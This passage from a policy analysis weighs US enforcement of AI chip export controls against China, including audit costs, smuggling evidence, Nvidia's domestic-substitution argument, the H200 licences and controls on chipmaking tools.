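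Export auditors could read contracts and bills as well as count servers. If this doubled the price of each audit, the total cost of audits would rise from $7.2 million to $9.7 million a year. But if the audits also exposed as much illegal renting as smuggling, the cost per chip would fall from $1,800 to about $1,200. BIS could make this possible by requiring data centres, as a condition of the licence, to show auditors their customer records. Tenants would object to auditors seeing what they do with the chips, but the auditors would only need to know who each tenant is, who owns it and how many chips it uses.

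### Whether withholding chips slows China down

A government could enforce the rules perfectly and still gain nothing if Chinese companies can build good AI with fewer chips, or can make enough chips of their own.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI. One reason is smuggling, which better enforcement could reduce. Another is that developers can increasingly improve their models through more efficient algorithms and designs, without more computing power. The paper cites DeepSeek, which released a strong model for far less money than its American competitors by managing memory better and training on synthetic data. It adds that countries also compete on how quickly people adopt AI, and that smaller models on ordinary hardware are often good enough for that.

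These points weaken the claim that chips decide everything more than the claim that chips matter. American companies can copy an efficient method, especially one a competitor has published, and then run it on many more chips. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls appear to limit Chinese companies' computing resources. It recommends adding other controls, such as checks on who uses powerful models through the cloud, rather than dropping chip controls.

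The chipmaker Nvidia has long argued that if American companies can't sell to China, Chinese customers will buy from Huawei and other local firms, which will use the revenue to design better chips. The controls would then speed up the industry they were meant to hold back. James (2026) says in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Chinese chips have already cornered the local market.

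The H200 licences were a partial test of whether the controls were the main reason for China's push to make its own chips. If they were, allowing sales should have weakened that push, but Beijing held back imports of chips that Washington had approved for sale. China therefore seems likely to support its own chipmakers whatever the United States does now. Nvidia could fairly answer that the test came too late, because Beijing might have felt less need for its own chips if the United States had never imposed the controls in 2022.

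The argument is also weaker against enforcement than against the controls themselves. The Chinese government already knows that the United States may cut off China's chip supply at any time. Catching another 5% of smuggled chips would give it little more reason to invest in Chinese factories, though it would send a few more customers to Huawei.

The lengths to which Chinese companies will go to get American chips are the best evidence that the controls still constrain them. In October a Chinese university agreed to pay 437,350 yuan (a little over $60,000) each for two H200 cards, according to EconoTimes. That is nearly twice the $33,000 per chip in the earlier server example. If Chinese chips were as good and easy to get, buyers would have no reason to pay so much, and it would be hard to explain why smugglers supplied about a third of China's AI computing power. A global shortage could explain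 part of the price, but it would not explain why smugglers use false labels and shell companies.

Politicians' assessments deserve less weight. After a classified briefing in April 2026, two Republican chairmen said that controls on chips and chipmaking machines had strengthened America's advantage (House Intelligence Committee, *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China*, 2026). They may have seen good evidence, but the public cannot check it, and both wanted tighter controls. They also listed distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) among the ways China gets around the rules, but no measure that tracks chips can prevent distillation.

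At a House hearing that January, lawmakers and expert witnesses played down fears that China was about to overtake the United States in AI but warned against giving it more advanced American chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026). These views are consistent, because a shortage of chips may be one reason China hasn't caught up.

The effect of a given number of chips on Chinese AI is unclear. If smugglers supply a third of China's computing power and enforcement stops a tenth of the smuggling, China's total falls by about 3%. A company that loses 3% of its chips might finish training a model a few days late. Stopping half of the smuggling would cut the total by about 17%, which could force companies to choose between training new models and serving customers. Small improvements in enforcement may therefore barely affect Chinese AI, even if their cost per chip is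 low.

For the most part, this objection lowers the value of every measure equally. If withholding a chip is worth half as much to the United States as supporters believe, every measure is worth half as much. Officers abroad would still cost less per chip than investigators, but Congress would have less reason to pay for either.

Two parts of the argument do affect how the measures rank. If China will soon make enough good chips itself, measures that start early are worth more. Suppose that American chips stop mattering to China at the end of 2030. Agents whom BIS hires in early 2027 would have almost four years to work, while new security hardware that starts at the end of 2029 would have one. The hardware would cost as much to design as if American chips mattered for longer, but sellers would have much less time to put it into enough chips to make a difference.

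Chinese production also depends on foreign machines, and a factory that can't get new machines or spare parts will make fewer chips. *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026) quotes Mast as saying that without American and allied tools China "can't make their own chips". That is too strong, since Huawei already sells AI chips and not all of them contain TSMC's dies. If domestic production is the greater threat, BIS should put more of its effort into cases like Applied Materials. Investigators can switch from servers to chipmaking machines, and the whistleblower bill could be extended to cover those machines, but software that reports a GPU's location can't stop a lithography tool from reaching a Chinese factory.
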